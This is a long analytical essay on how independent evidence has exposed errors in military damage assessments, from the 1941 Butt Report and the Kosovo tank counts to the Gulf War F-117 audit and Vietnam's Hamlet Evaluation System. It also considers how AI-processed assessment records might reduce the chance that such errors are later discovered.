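# Independent ground truth for checking AI-generated military assessments

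## Military assessments and what makes a check on them independent

A military assessment is a judgement that staff report to a commander about what an operation achieved or what state the enemy is in. Commanders use assessments to decide whether to attack a target again, and governments use them to tell the public how a war is going. Assessments are hardest to make where observers can see least, such as underground or inside a collapsed building. The ground truth is what is true there, or the best direct observation of it. Wartime assessments have often differed from the ground truth, and the people who discovered this were often outsiders with their own evidence.

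### One strike, from sensor to headquarters

On 22 June 2025, American B-2 bombers attacked Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant dug into a mountain, as part of strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites. Four days later General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained the attack to reporters alongside Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The transcript, Iran Watch's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Joint Chiefs of Staff Chairman Gen. Dan Caine* (2025), gives an unusually full public account of a single strike.

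Officers of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon's specialists in deeply buried targets, had studied Fordow for more than 15 years, including its geology and exhaust shafts. Planners chose a 30,000-pound bomb that drives deep into the ground before it explodes, and selected a fuse setting for each one. The crews aimed six bombs at each of two ventilation shafts. At each shaft, the first bomb was meant to knock away a concrete cap that the Iranians had put over the opening, the next four to fall through the shaft and explode in the rooms below, and the sixth to serve as a reserve in case another failed. Afterwards, Caine said the military knew that the crews had released the bombs at the right speed and that the bombs had gone to their aim points and exploded. He based the claim about the explosions on unspecified intelligence and reports from crews in trailing jets, who saw the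 flash.

Nobody observed the rooms inside the target. Caine said there was no video from there, and a bomb of this kind leaves no ordinary crater for a satellite to photograph. He described blast and overpressure tearing through the tunnels, but he based that description on what he called "our extensive modeling".

Battle damage assessment uses such observations to estimate the damage an attack did to its target. *What Counts as a Win?*, an article in the online law and security journal Just Security, sets out three questions for assessors, which American practice treats as successive phases. Assessors first ask what the attack broke (physical damage), then whether the target can still do its job (functional damage), and finally how the attack affected the whole target system. At Fordow, the questions are what state the shafts and halls are in, whether the centrifuges can still enrich uranium,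 and how long Iran's nuclear programme would need to recover. Each answer depends on the one before it and is further removed from what sensors can detect.

Caine said that the armed forces leave this judgement to the intelligence agencies: "By design, we don't grade our own homework." The first estimate came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is itself part of the Pentagon. About a day after the attack, according to ABC News (2025), it estimated that the strikes had set the nuclear programme back by "months". It thought they had sealed the entrances to two of the three sites but left the lower structures intact. Hegseth told reporters that the report was preliminary, low-confidence and not coordinated with other agencies. He countered it with a statement by the CIA director that several key facilities would take years to rebuild. Senators who had attended a classified briefing were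 less sure of any figure. John Cornyn, a Republican who thought the mission had met its goals, said in Military.com's *Pentagon Presses Iran Strike Claims as Briefed Senators Point to Unknown Effects* (2025) that he did not think anybody had been underground to look. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, said the final damage assessment was still to come.

Estimates of a programme's delay in "months" or "years" are indicators, which are numbers or grades that stand in for something nobody has directly observed. Staff produce indicators for ordinary targets too. Diehl and Sloan (2005), in *Battle Damage Assessment*, described a database that their Pentagon test programme set up for US forces in Korea. Each target had an identification number, a hit-or-no-hit entry, a damage assessment and a recommendation on whether to attack again. An officer who consults such a table sees "hit" but not the quality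 of the evidence behind it, such as whether cloud covered half the photograph.

A force's after-action record consists of the reports, imagery and logs it keeps after an operation. For Fordow, it probably includes the fuse settings, release data, crews' accounts, images and modelling. Such records have often been poorly organized. Diehl and Sloan found that during a 2002 exercise in Korea, damage information was scattered across many unconnected places and incompatible message formats delayed mission reports by 24 hours. They saw similar reporting problems in the campaigns in Afghanistan and Iraq. These problems are a good reason to put all the records on one platform, although a mistake there would then reach everyone who uses it.

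The White House issued a release in the week of the strike, before the record was available. In it, now archived by the American Presidency Project, Caine cited initial assessments of "extremely severe damage" at all three sites, and Hegseth said the bombing had "obliterated" Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons. Hegseth added that the impact lay under a mountain of rubble, so anyone who doubted the damage was only trying to undermine the president. But rubble would hide the result whether the strike had succeeded or failed.

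Several bodies could examine the verdict later. The Pentagon's inspector general audits and investigates the department under statutory protection, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits for Congress. Both would normally start from the after-action record. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, could start from the site itself, but 17 months after the strikes Iran had still not let them into the bombed sites, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

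### Three levels of independence

An independent check uses different evidence and different processing from the assessment it tests, and the people who run it have no stake in the result. A check can meet any one of these three conditions without meeting the other two.

Software engineers have long divided independence in a similar way. NASA's software handbook describes technical, managerial and cost independence for the outside teams that verify its programs. Roughly, this means the team forms its own view of the problem, answers to other managers and controls its own budget. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, call independence the "most misunderstood" feature of such work. NASA paid for it because new tools and perspectives revealed problems in the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station well into their operation, after the agency's best engineers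 had been over them. A team that checks software can normally get the code itself, but someone who checks a strike may never get near the target, so military assessments need a separate level of independence for evidence.

Different evidence means observations made in another way, such as by a soldier standing beside a wreck instead of a camera above it. At Fordow, the flash that the trailing crews saw was different evidence from the release data. If they had seen no flash, that could have revealed that a bomb had failed to explode. But the crews belonged to the force that made the attack, so their reports were not institutionally independent.

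Different processing means that other people, methods or software turn the evidence into a judgement. In the 2002 exercise, Diehl and Sloan watched analysts assess damage almost entirely from imagery, although the simulation could supply reports from more than 50 other collection sources. A second team using its own methods on the same images might well have caught a misread photograph. It would have had little chance of detecting a good decoy, of the kind Serbian forces set out for NATO's pilots in Kosovo in 1999, because both teams would have relied on the same misleading images.

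A check is institutionally independent if the institution making it gains nothing from either answer. Hegseth read reporters a long list of people who agreed that the damage was great, among them the chief of staff of the Israeli military, a spokesman for the Iranian foreign ministry and Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA. Israel had a stake because it had bombed Iran's nuclear sites itself. Grossi's agency had taken no part in the attack, so his remark about "enormous damage" is the most independent of these statements at the institutional level. But his inspectors had not been inside after the strikes, so the IAEA, like the Americans, knew about the damage only from a distance. The transcript mentions no inspection inside the mountain.

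Having a stake is a matter of degree. An earlier edition of GAO's government auditing standards requires auditors to have both independence of mind and independence in appearance. The first means that no influence bends their professional judgement, and the second means that no circumstances would lead a reasonable, informed outsider to suspect such influence. The Defense Intelligence Agency's estimate of "months" shows how assessors can have the first without the second. Its analysts reported a finding that their department's leadership plainly did not want, which suggests independence of mind. But they worked for the secretary who was then telling the country that the mission had succeeded, so an outsider would have had reason to doubt them if they had reported "years".

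The CIA's check on US Central Command's damage estimates in the 1991 Gulf War used different evidence and came from a different institution. Central Command, which ran the war, relied on pilot reports and its own operational measures. According to Just Security, the command estimated that air power had eliminated nearly half of the elite armoured divisions of Iraq's Republican Guard before the ground war began. CIA analysts, who worked from satellite imagery, found far less damage. The disagreement showed that at least one estimate was wrong, but not which one. The ground campaign revealed that Central Command had overestimated the damage, as many of the tanks turned out to be in working order.

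Some second opinions are not independent at any of the levels. Diehl and Sloan noted that commanders increasingly accepted a computer model's prediction of damage, based on the weapon and the target, instead of an assessment after the strike. The prediction comes from the attacker's own staff and contains no observation of the result. Something similar happened in the public case for Fordow, where modelling helped to design the attack and then supplied the description of the damage. If the planners had misjudged the layout of the tunnels, the plan and the damage estimate would probably have contained the same mistake.

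### The weak claim and the strong claim

In all the checks so far, people did the processing, or at least used separate tools. That is changing. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's AI model Claude in the 2026 war with Iran through the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-supported platform for intelligence, targeting and command. If AI comes to process what the sensors collect after a strike, organise the after-action record, and help the auditors who later read that record, the institutions would stay formally separate while their evidence and processing converged. It is unclear what could then show an assessment to be wrong.

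The weak claim about errors in AI-generated assessments is that people will find them later and less often, and the strong claim is that people will never find them. Let *h* be the chance that somebody exposes a given error in any one year, and assume for simplicity that it stays constant. The chance that the error is still undiscovered after *t* years is then (1 − *h*)^*t*. To use invented values, about 11 per cent of errors remain undiscovered after ten years if *h* is 20 per cent, and about 82 per cent do if *h* is 2 per cent. The weak claim holds that AI lowers *h*, and the strong claim holds that *h* falls to zero.

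*h* reaches zero only if every route to discovery closes, including those that involve no records. In 2003 American commanders believed that a missile strike had killed Ali Hassan al-Majid, the Iraqi official whom the press called "Chemical Ali". Months later he was captured alive. His capture would have exposed the error no matter how much software was shared upstream. That route to discovery was open because American forces occupied Iraq, and nobody has that kind of access to Fordow.

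Some errors also cannot be detected from the after-action record, whoever reads it. Just Security recounts that in the campaign against the Islamic State in Syria, coalition teams often judged from overhead imagery that a strike had harmed few civilians, and local sources later reported many dead. Military reviews confirmed some of these reports. In other cases, officials acknowledged the deaths only years later, after pressure from journalists and non-governmental organisations. An image of a roof does not show who was under it, so a person or machine analysing the same file again would probably repeat the original finding. The record therefore provides no independent check on errors of this type, but surviving witnesses can provide one if someone asks them.

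The weak claim rests on much weaker assumptions and is still serious. A commander has to decide within hours or days whether to strike again, so a correction that arrives ten years later doesn't help. Late corrections also deprive assessors of feedback they could use to learn how often they are wrong.

The count of exposed errors would not settle whether the weak claim had come true, either. Suppose investigators used to expose ten wrong assessments in every hundred strikes and now expose five. Assessors could be making half as many mistakes, or investigators could be catching half as large a share of them, and the after-action record alone cannot show which.

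## Ground surveys that exposed wartime errors

Most wartime claims about bombing are never checked against better evidence than the attacker's own. Claims about three air campaigns were checked this way: Britain's night raids of 1941, the Anglo-American bombing of Germany as a whole, and NATO's attacks on Yugoslav forces in Kosovo in 1999. The better evidence for the 1941 raids was a set of photographs, while in Germany and Kosovo investigators visited the bombed sites.

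### The Butt Report, 1941

When the Second World War began, the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command had no real way to tell whether its raids had succeeded beyond the crews' word that they had bombed the target. The Air Ministry wanted to verify these reports, and by 1941 the air force was fitting bombers with cameras that took a photograph when the crew released the bombs.

Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's chief scientific adviser, had David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet's secretariat, compare 633 of these photographs with the crews' claims. Butt's report, circulated on 18 August 1941, covered night raids in June and July. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, one in three had come within five miles of it. This was a lenient test, since a circle with a five-mile radius covers nearly 79 square miles. The share that came this close was two in three over French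 ports, one in four over Germany, and one in ten over the smoky industrial towns of the Ruhr. It was two in five with a full moon and one in fifteen with a new moon.

Even these figures overstated Bomber Command's performance, because they covered only aircraft whose crews reported an attack and left out those that turned back with faulty equipment or never found the target. The photographs showed where the bombs were falling but little about the damage.

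The check was mostly independent. The air force owned the cameras, but the shutter opened when the bombs fell, regardless of what the crew believed. Butt was a civilian working for the cabinet and had no raids of his own to defend. Senior RAF commanders replied that his statistics were faulty and commissioned another study, which arrived in September. It extrapolated from the damage German bombs had done to British cities and calculated that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns. It did not address Butt's question, which was where British bombs were landing. Post-war studies supported him, finding that 49 per cent of the bombs Bomber Command dropped between May 1940 and May 1941 fell in open country.

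Butt's correction came within weeks of the raids he studied. The war was nearly two years old by then, but the correction was still early enough to affect the bombing. Bomber Command invested in radio navigation aids and turned from single factories to whole towns, which took much less accuracy to hit.

### The United States Strategic Bombing Survey

In November 1944 Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, set up the Strategic Bombing Survey on President Roosevelt's instructions. Its staff had better access to a bombed country than almost any investigators before or since. From a headquarters in Teddington, near London, the Survey sent teams to examine targets as the Allied armies captured them. They read German records and interrogated German officials, including the surviving senior members of the regime. They could not enter only the areas under Soviet control. They published their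 main report on Europe in October 1945, eventually with some 200 supporting volumes, and then moved on to Japan.

Allied planners left Germany's electricity network alone during the war because they judged it well organised and hard to knock out. The Survey reversed that estimate after learning that the Germans themselves had known the network was vulnerable, and it concluded that attacks would have had a severe effect. With no bomb damage to inspect, the evidence had to come from German files and witnesses. That evidence is much firmer on what the Germans thought of their network than on what an attack would have done, which remains a judgement about something that never happened.

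However, enemy records also contain errors. German documents put aircraft production at 15,596 in 1942, before the Allies had attacked the plants, and at 39,807 in 1944, which would suggest that the attacks failed. But few of the new aircraft seem to have reached combat, and Germany's air generals could not explain where they had gone. Factory managers under a dictatorship had reasons to report high output, and the Survey suspected that some of the aircraft had never existed.

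The Survey's impartiality was open to doubt from the start. Henry "Hap" Arnold, the head of the US Army Air Forces, established it with Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe. Arnold wanted a prominent public figure as chairman but settled for the lesser-known Franklin D'Olier. Civilians held most of the influential posts, but the only board member who knew how staffs plan strategic bombing was Orvil Anderson, an air force general serving as an adviser. The Survey's tasks included judging the importance of air power and helping to plan the future armed forces, and Arnold's service had a large stake in the outcome of both. Its best-known conclusion was that Allied air power had been "decisive" in western Europe.

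Yet the same investigators found that the raids on ball-bearing factories, in which many bombers were lost, had no measurable effect on essential war production. They also conceded that they could not separate the effects of bombing from Germany's general collapse in 1945. In GAO's auditing terms, the Survey seems to have had considerable independence of mind but fairly little independence in appearance. Its unwelcome findings are therefore easier to trust than its favourable verdict. The findings came about a year after the teams started work and roughly two years after the heaviest ball-bearing raids.

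### Kosovo: claims from the air

After the 1991 Gulf War, GAO auditors tested the air campaign's claims largely against American records. In Kosovo, investigators could also check claims on the ground, because NATO troops moved into the province as soon as the bombing stopped.

In spring 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to end Serbian violence against Kosovo's Albanian majority, but committed no ground troops to the fighting. On 10 June the Pentagon put Yugoslav losses in Kosovo at about 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and 450 guns and mortars. William Cohen, the defence secretary, said that NATO had destroyed more than half of the artillery and more than a third of the armoured vehicles. *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), a RAND study for the US Army, noted that the Pentagon's chart did not specify whether its numbers meant vehicles destroyed, damaged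 or merely attacked.

Doubts surfaced within a week. On 16 June the Serbian general Nebojsa Pavkovic said that his army had lost 13 tanks, six carriers and 27 guns. He was an unreliable source, since he also claimed to have shot down 47 NATO aircraft, but reporters on the ground found little to contradict him. According to *Kosovo and the Current Myth of Information Superiority* (Thomas, 2000), a Newsweek reporter drove around Kosovo for ten days and found one destroyed tank. The Independent's *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* described a 400-mile tour of heavily bombed areas with much the same result. In July General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, told the Senate that stories about NATO aircraft hitting decoys and missing tanks were disinformation. By then he had lowered his figures slightly, to 110 tanks, 210 carriers and 449 guns and mortars.

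The size of the error mattered because NATO defence ministers had secretly discussed a ground invasion in late May. Clark later cut his figures again, removing 17 tanks and 57 carriers. Thomas calculated that these amounted to nearly two reinforced infantry battalions, which an invading force would have found intact.

### What the survey team found

In July 1999 Clark sent the Munitions Effectiveness Assessment Team into Kosovo. *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, in The Independent, puts the team at 35 experts, while Nardulli and colleagues count 30 military members, most of them American. The team visited 429 locations on foot and by helicopter and interviewed witnesses. Some sites were already three months old, and the newest were four weeks old.

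Their findings fed into a larger exercise under Brigadier General John Corley of the US Air Force. Stephen Aubin's article *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (Air Force Magazine, 2000) described 200 people working around the clock for nine weeks. They looked for other evidence to support each of 1,955 pilot reports claiming a hit on a mobile target.

NATO presented the results on 16 September. Pilots had reported 181 strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns, which are artillery pieces on tracks and look like tanks from the air. Corley's group sorted these reports as follows:

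| Result | Strikes |
|---|---|
| Wreck found on site | 26 |
| Accepted on evidence from several sources | 67 |
| Duplicate reports of the same hit | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Decoys | 9 |

NATO added the top two rows together and announced 93 successful strikes on tanks. It also announced 153 on armoured carriers and 389 on artillery and mortars.

The fall from 120 to 93 understates the correction, because the meaning of the number also changed. Cohen had spoken of destroying vehicles. In September NATO was counting vehicles "successfully struck", which a British defence minister explained in Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament, meant destroyed or damaged. NATO had physical evidence of destruction for 26 of the 93 tanks and self-propelled guns, and for 12 of the 153 carriers. Clark estimated that the Yugoslav army had kept about 350 tanks in Kosovo. NATO's count of strikes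 was about a quarter of that total, and the wrecks were 7 per cent of it.

### The missing wrecks

In May 2000 Newsweek published lower figures, which John Barry and Evan Thomas had taken from the survey team's August 1999 draft report. The figures were 14 tanks, 18 armoured carriers and 20 artillery pieces. The tank figure was lower than NATO's 26 wrecks because it left out 12 self-propelled guns. Newsweek accused the US Air Force of suppressing the draft.

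The air force's defenders answered that Newsweek had misunderstood the team's purpose. Aubin quoted its deputy leader, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Duvall: "Our job was not to account for successful strikes." The team had gone to study how well particular bombs worked, so it examined whatever equipment remained. By July the Serbs had had weeks to tow away anything worth repairing, as armies normally do. Rebecca Grant, a former air force consultant on the campaign, wrote in Air Force Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) that the Serbs brought in about a hundred heavy transporters during the withdrawal. She also pointed out that all 26 wrecks were beyond repair, which is what the team would have found if the Serbs had salvaged everything else.

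Barry replied in Air Force Magazine's *Letters* (2000) that the team had gone to almost every site where a pilot claimed a kill and searched the craters without finding debris. He accepted that the Serbs might have removed damaged vehicles, but not that they had cleaned out every crater. The draft also reported no drag marks or tracks from heavy transporters. Corley had told the press in September that scars in the earth, where the Serbs had towed equipment away, were "clearly evident in multiple examples". According to Barry, NATO analysts had watched perhaps 90 per cent of the withdrawal and picked out only a few damaged vehicles.

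Aubin replied that analysts watching the withdrawal could not have seen equipment that had left earlier through gaps in NATO's surveillance. Corley had also shown video of transporters carrying armoured vehicles under tarpaulins. Aubin did not address the drag marks.

This dispute depends on how likely a vehicle, once hit, was to still be there for the team to find, and nobody measured that. If it was very likely, NATO hit few vehicles. For NATO's figures to be right, the Serbs must have repaired, driven off or hauled away 67 of 93 tanks and self-propelled guns and 141 of 153 carriers by July.

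There is some evidence that wrecks did disappear. Phil Haun flew A-10 ground-attack aircraft over Kosovo, and eleven years later he went back to some of the places he had bombed. In *Attacking Fielded Forces* (2019), he reported that villagers at one site remembered several damaged vehicles, which either the Serbs or NATO peacekeepers had towed away. The peacekeepers kept no adequate forensic record of what they removed. Haun judged that, of the vehicles he had attacked, the Serbs abandoned only those he hit in the last days of the war.

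The timing of the strikes makes this explanation harder to apply to the whole campaign. Grant's figures imply about 250 validated strikes of all kinds between 1 and 9 June. If the Serbs generally abandoned what NATO hit in the final days, the team should have found many fresh wrecks. In May 2000 The Independent reported that the air force document listed 58 accurate strikes for the entire war. The gap is wide but not conclusive, because some vehicles hit in June could still have been drivable and the Serbs had until 20 June to leave.

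Nardulli and colleagues considered both sides and agreed more with Newsweek on destruction. They thought the Yugoslav forces had few heavy transporters, little reason to risk air attack to recover wrecks, and high morale when they drove out. Near Mount Pastrik, where a pilot at the September briefing said a B-52 raid had destroyed "quite a few vehicles", the survey team found neither wrecks nor fragments. The RAND team concluded that the extent of the damage was uncertain but that NATO had probably destroyed few heavy weapons outright. Some bombs could have narrowly missed, and others could have broken a track or an engine that the crew then fixed on the spot.

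Nardulli and colleagues also consulted a source independent of NATO. Under a regional arms-control agreement, Yugoslavia declared its holdings each year, and its declared tanks fell from 1,025 in January 1999 to 1,016 in January 2000. They warned that the declarations might be false and that an army's stock changes for many reasons. The declared fall of nine is also too small to match the 14 tank wrecks the survey team counted in Kosovo, unless Yugoslavia had replaced some of its losses, left some vehicles out of the declaration, or misreported the total.

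Nearly everyone in the argument had a stake in it. Corley headed studies and analysis for US Air Forces in Europe, whose pilots had flown many of the missions. The Air Force Association, which exists to support the service, publishes Air Force Magazine. RAND's sponsor was the army, which benefits when air power alone looks weak. Grant described the wrecked tanks as pawns in a long contest between the two services' doctrines. The survey team was institutionally close to the force it was checking, which makes its finding of so few wrecks more credible, just as similar closeness made the Survey's 1945 verdict on ball bearings more credible.

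NATO corrected its totals about three months after the war, but the team's draft did not become public until eleven months after the war. Aubin denied any suppression and said the army, GAO and others had received copies, but Barry said GAO had not received one.

### What a second source added

NATO's final count depended on 67 tank strikes that it accepted without a wreck, and on hundreds of similar cases for carriers and guns. Under a rule that Grant described as strict, analysts accepted a pilot's report only if at least one other source, from a list of fifteen kinds, agreed with it. These included findings on the ground, cockpit video, images from before and after the strike, reports from human sources, and interviews with the airborne controllers who directed attacks. Analysts rejected nearly half of the reports for lack of a second source.

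A second source helps confirm a pilot's report only if it would look different had the pilot been wrong. Aubin confirmed that 55 per cent of the validated strikes rested on the pilot's report and one other source. Barry, citing air force documents, wrote that in just over 40 per cent of those cases the other source was a flash detected by an infrared satellite. By these figures, more than a fifth of all the validated strikes rested on a pilot's report and a satellite-detected flash. In his reply, Aubin did not dispute the satellite figure, but he maintained that the second source in the 55 per cent was strong enough to remove all doubt.

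A bomb makes much the same flash whether it lands on a tank, a decoy or an empty field. As at Fordow, the flash shows that the bomb exploded but not what it hit. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the pilots' claims are correct and that the satellite detects a flash for 95 per cent of claims, whether correct or mistaken. When it detects a flash, the chance that the pilot was right is still one half.

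A controller in another aircraft is a somewhat better check than the pilot's own report, since he can catch a pilot who has bombed the wrong hillside. But he sees the same object from a similar height, as does a cockpit camera. With the Maverick missile, according to Haun, the picture also cut out when the missile left the aircraft. Before-and-after images may reveal real damage, but according to Thomas, the Serbs knew roughly when reconnaissance flights and satellites would pass, so they left real armoured vehicles out for the cameras and moved them before the strike. In some cases they put an old tractor in the tank's place, with a telephone pole attached for a gun. The reconnaissance image would then have matched the pilot's report, and both would have been wrong about what the bomb hit.

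The dispute over artillery suggests that the method could inflate a total as well as reduce it. Pilots claimed 857 hits on artillery positions. NATO's Joint Analysis Center, according to Barry, estimated that they had hit 341 at most, and the survey team did not consider artillery positions because nobody could confirm that the positions had contained guns. Corley's group nevertheless validated 389. Aubin's letter defended the 389 as the product of satellite images, video and other intelligence combined, but did not explain why it exceeded the Center's maximum.

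When Haun returned to Kosovo in 2010, he tested this kind of reasoning on a single building. On 12 May 1999 he had spotted a long barn near the village of Viti, where intelligence had placed Serbian armour. Freshly dug earth banks of the sort that shelter tanks stood close by, and muddy tracks led from them to the barn. He bombed the barn, directed two Turkish F-16s onto it, and watched it burn with an odd yellowish-green smoke. Pilots from his squadron had seen similar smoke the day before, when they strafed a building after drone surveillance had shown the Serbs moving military vehicles into it.

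Haun counted the strike as a success for eleven years, until he visited the farm and the owners' son told him that the Serbs had kept tanks in the barn but had driven them out the day before the attack. The family had then moved in a car, a tractor and 60 sheep, all of which burned. Every clue Haun had relied on was accurate, and the Turkish pilots could have provided a second source if analysts had asked for one, but only the people who lived there knew that the tanks had gone.

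At another site, villagers confirmed his report of hitting a self-propelled gun, including the direction the missile came from. Haun chose the six sites he visited because they were near main roads, away from unexploded bombs, and he could find them on satellite maps. They were not a random sample of strikes, so nobody can use them to calculate how often NATO's pilots were wrong. He recommended that in future wars assessment teams enter with the ground forces, before anyone moves the wrecks.

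## Auditors, inspectors and researchers who exposed errors in official records

Many investigators never reach the target, or reach it after someone has cleared the site. They can still find errors by looking for differences between what a force announced and the records it kept at the time.

### The Gulf War audit

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon told Congress that the F-117, a stealth aircraft that drops laser-guided bombs at night, had hit its targets with 80 per cent of its bombs. Senator David Pryor and Representative John Dingell asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) to test such claims so that Congress could judge future weapons purchases. The auditors worked from July 1992 to December 1995 and published a short summary, *Operation Desert Storm* (1996). After the Pentagon declassified about 85 per cent of the secret material, GAO released a full version under the same title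 (1997).

The auditors were the first to match the war's strike records with its damage records, target by target. The strike records came from an air force database covering 862 targets, and the damage records came from the Defense Intelligence Agency. The auditors also interviewed more than 100 pilots. To test the F-117's hit rate, they used a database kept by the aircraft's wing. After each night's raids, the wing's analysts had watched the aircraft's video, logged each bomb as a hit or a miss, and sometimes typed a comment.

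The wing had logged 1,677 hits. For 535 of them, nearly a third, the auditors found either no video to support the hit or another entry that seemed to contradict it:

| Problem with the reported hit | Number |
|---|---|
| The entry gave a distance by which the bomb missed its aim point | 360 |
| No video of the mission existed | 96 |
| The video was faulty or did not show the impact | 69 |
| A comment contradicted the hit | 49 |

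Some hits had more than one problem. The comments included "Hit on wrong bunker" and a note that the bomb was a dud.

The 360 hits with a recorded miss distance are weaker evidence of error than they look. Half the bombs landed within five metres of the aim point, and a former intelligence officer of the wing argued, reasonably, that a large bomb landing four feet from a radar does its job. But one landed about 165 metres away. In peacetime training the wing had called anything beyond three feet a gross error and counted a drop without video as a miss. During the war its officers instead used their own judgement of whether a bomb had probably harmed the enemy. The air force nevertheless told the public that a bomb that hit the right building in the wrong spot counted as a miss.

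Where no video existed, the wing accepted the pilot's claim. Air force analysts credited pilots of A-10 ground-attack aircraft with only one tank for every three claimed. The wing justified the difference by citing the F-117's superior accuracy, but its figures were supposed to establish that accuracy.

The auditors gave no single hit rate for the F-117, only a range from about 55 per cent if none of the 535 doubtful hits counted to 80 per cent if all of them did. The better-known range of 41 to 60 per cent is the chance that a planned strike would hit. Pilots had dropped bombs on only 75 per cent of their planned strikes, mainly because of bad weather, and multiplying 55 and 80 per cent by 75 per cent gives 41 and 60. GAO mistakenly called this lower range a hit rate in its covering letter and compared it with the Pentagon's 80 per cent. The Pentagon made the same mistake in its written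 comments. It conceded that the 80 per cent was "exaggerated information" and then took credit for putting "two out of every five bombs" on target, which is below the auditors' minimum of 55 per cent for bombs actually dropped.

Strike records also contradicted General Buster Glosson's account to Congress of the attacks on the Baghdad nuclear research centre. He said a large raid by non-stealth F-16s failed, and four nights later a small group of F-117s destroyed three of the four reactors. The records showed that F-117s returned on seven more nights and dropped another 66 bombs. The Defense Intelligence Agency's final report, on the 42nd day of the war, judged the site severely degraded but recommended more strikes if the aim was to eliminate it.

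Gaps in the records left much that the auditors could not verify. The F-117 wing had recorded over some of its videos during the campaign, and others were missing, mislabelled or too poor to interpret. The auditors could not confirm the hits claimed for the F-111F, an older bomber, because its wing had recorded only whether at least one bomb struck the target. The damage reports did not cover every strategic target, and when several types of aircraft had attacked the same target, nobody could tell which had done the damage.

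Paul Kaminski, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, attacked the audit on this last point. *GAO Launches a Dud* (1996), an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quoted him as saying that GAO had given equal weight to every strike between two damage reports, so a first-night raid against intact defences counted the same as a later, easier one. That is a serious objection to GAO's comparison of expensive and cheap aircraft, but it does not affect the hit rate, which the auditors took from the wing's own log. The magazine also suspected bias, because one of the audit's authors had anonymously told the New York Times that "lies were told" to sell the next generation of weapons. The Air Force Association, which publishes the magazine, later defended the Kosovo figures too.

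Comparing these records could not have exposed the largest error. American planners had listed 21 nuclear, biological and chemical sites in Iraq, and wartime assessments counted 16 of them as destroyed. After the war, UN inspectors checked more than 60 locations for chemical weapons. At Khamisiyah, which was not on the planners' list, they found evidence that chemical weapons had been present during the bombing. Because nobody had identified the site, it had no strike record or damage report, and GAO could only note in 1997 that its analysis predated the revelations.

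The audit appeared more than five years after the war. By then the Pentagon had already cited the performance of stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs in its 1993 review of which weapons to buy.

### The Hamlet Evaluation System

In Vietnam the American command needed to measure how firmly the South Vietnamese government held the countryside, which was much harder to define than a hit. In October 1966 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, asked the CIA to design a computerised reporting system. The result, the Hamlet Evaluation System, ran from 1967 to 1973. Each month American advisers graded more than 11,000 hamlets in their districts from A, the most secure, to E, with a separate category for those controlled by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. Belcher points out in *Sensing, Territory, Population* that few advisers spoke good Vietnamese, so they depended heavily on local officials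 and interpreters.

In 1967 the army hired a private company, the Simulmatics Corporation, so that people with no stake in the system would test it. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) reported the results. Teams of American officers and civilian analysts questioned advisers in 40 districts, about 18 per cent of the districts that had advisers. In 28 of these districts, students from Saigon University separately interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials in 106 hamlets. The two groups kept apart in the field so that local people would not connect them. The company's analysts then used the interviews to grade the hamlets on the system's own scale and calculated the correlation with the advisers' grades, where 1 would mean that the two sets of grades moved exactly together and 0 that they were unrelated.

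| Compared with the adviser's grades | Overall | Security | Development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| The study's analysts | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Villagers | 0.07 | not calculated | not calculated |

Pool and colleagues concluded that the system was "basically sound" for following national and district trends, but not for judging single indicators in a single hamlet. The advisers' average grade was within one letter of the analysts' in 20 of the 28 districts, more than a letter too optimistic in seven, and more than a letter too pessimistic in one.

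Their own numbers support a harsher reading. Nearly half of the advisers named village and hamlet chiefs among their sources, so an adviser who agreed with a chief may have been repeating him. The analysts based their grades on the same interviews with chiefs and villagers, so their agreement with the advisers was not fully independent either. The villagers were the most independent source, and their grades hardly followed the advisers'. The two were within one letter of each other in 69 per cent of hamlets, but Pool and colleagues calculated that chance alone would have produced 67 per cent. However, the villagers could answer questions on only 16 of the system's 35 topics, and any noise in their answers would have lowered the correlation.

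The study measured reliability, meaning whether different observers gave similar grades, but its authors acknowledged that they could not measure whether the grades were true. They also acknowledged that the study provided no check on grades in the hamlets that the government controlled least, because interviewers could not work safely there.

The command soon changed the system anyway. Dell and Querubin (2016) write in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* that two 1968 studies, probably including this one, showed that advisers' subjective grades did not always match conditions. The United States hired a consulting firm to devise a more objective system. Advisers now answered 169 monthly and quarterly questions about security, politics and the economy, and a computer calculated the grade.

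The computer sorted most of the questions into 19 groups and scored each group with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities as evidence comes in. It began by treating the five classes from A to E as equally likely. For every question, it had a table of how likely each answer was in a hamlet of each class. It multiplied these likelihoods together and rescaled the results to add up to one:

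P(class | answers) ∝ 1/5 × P(answer 1 | class) × P(answer 2 | class) × …

An A was worth five points, a B four, and so on down to one for an E. The computer averaged these points, weighted by the probabilities, to get the group's score, which it rounded to the nearest whole number. It then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one overall grade.

Suppose, with invented values, that the answer "no guerrillas seen" has a likelihood of 0.9 in an A hamlet, 0.7 in a B, 0.4 in a C, 0.2 in a D and 0.1 in an E. One such answer gives a score of 3.9, which rounds to 4, a B. Three answers with the same likelihoods give 4.6, which rounds to 5, an A. Because the rule treats each answer as new evidence, the hamlet rises to an A even if all three came from one official who had not looked.

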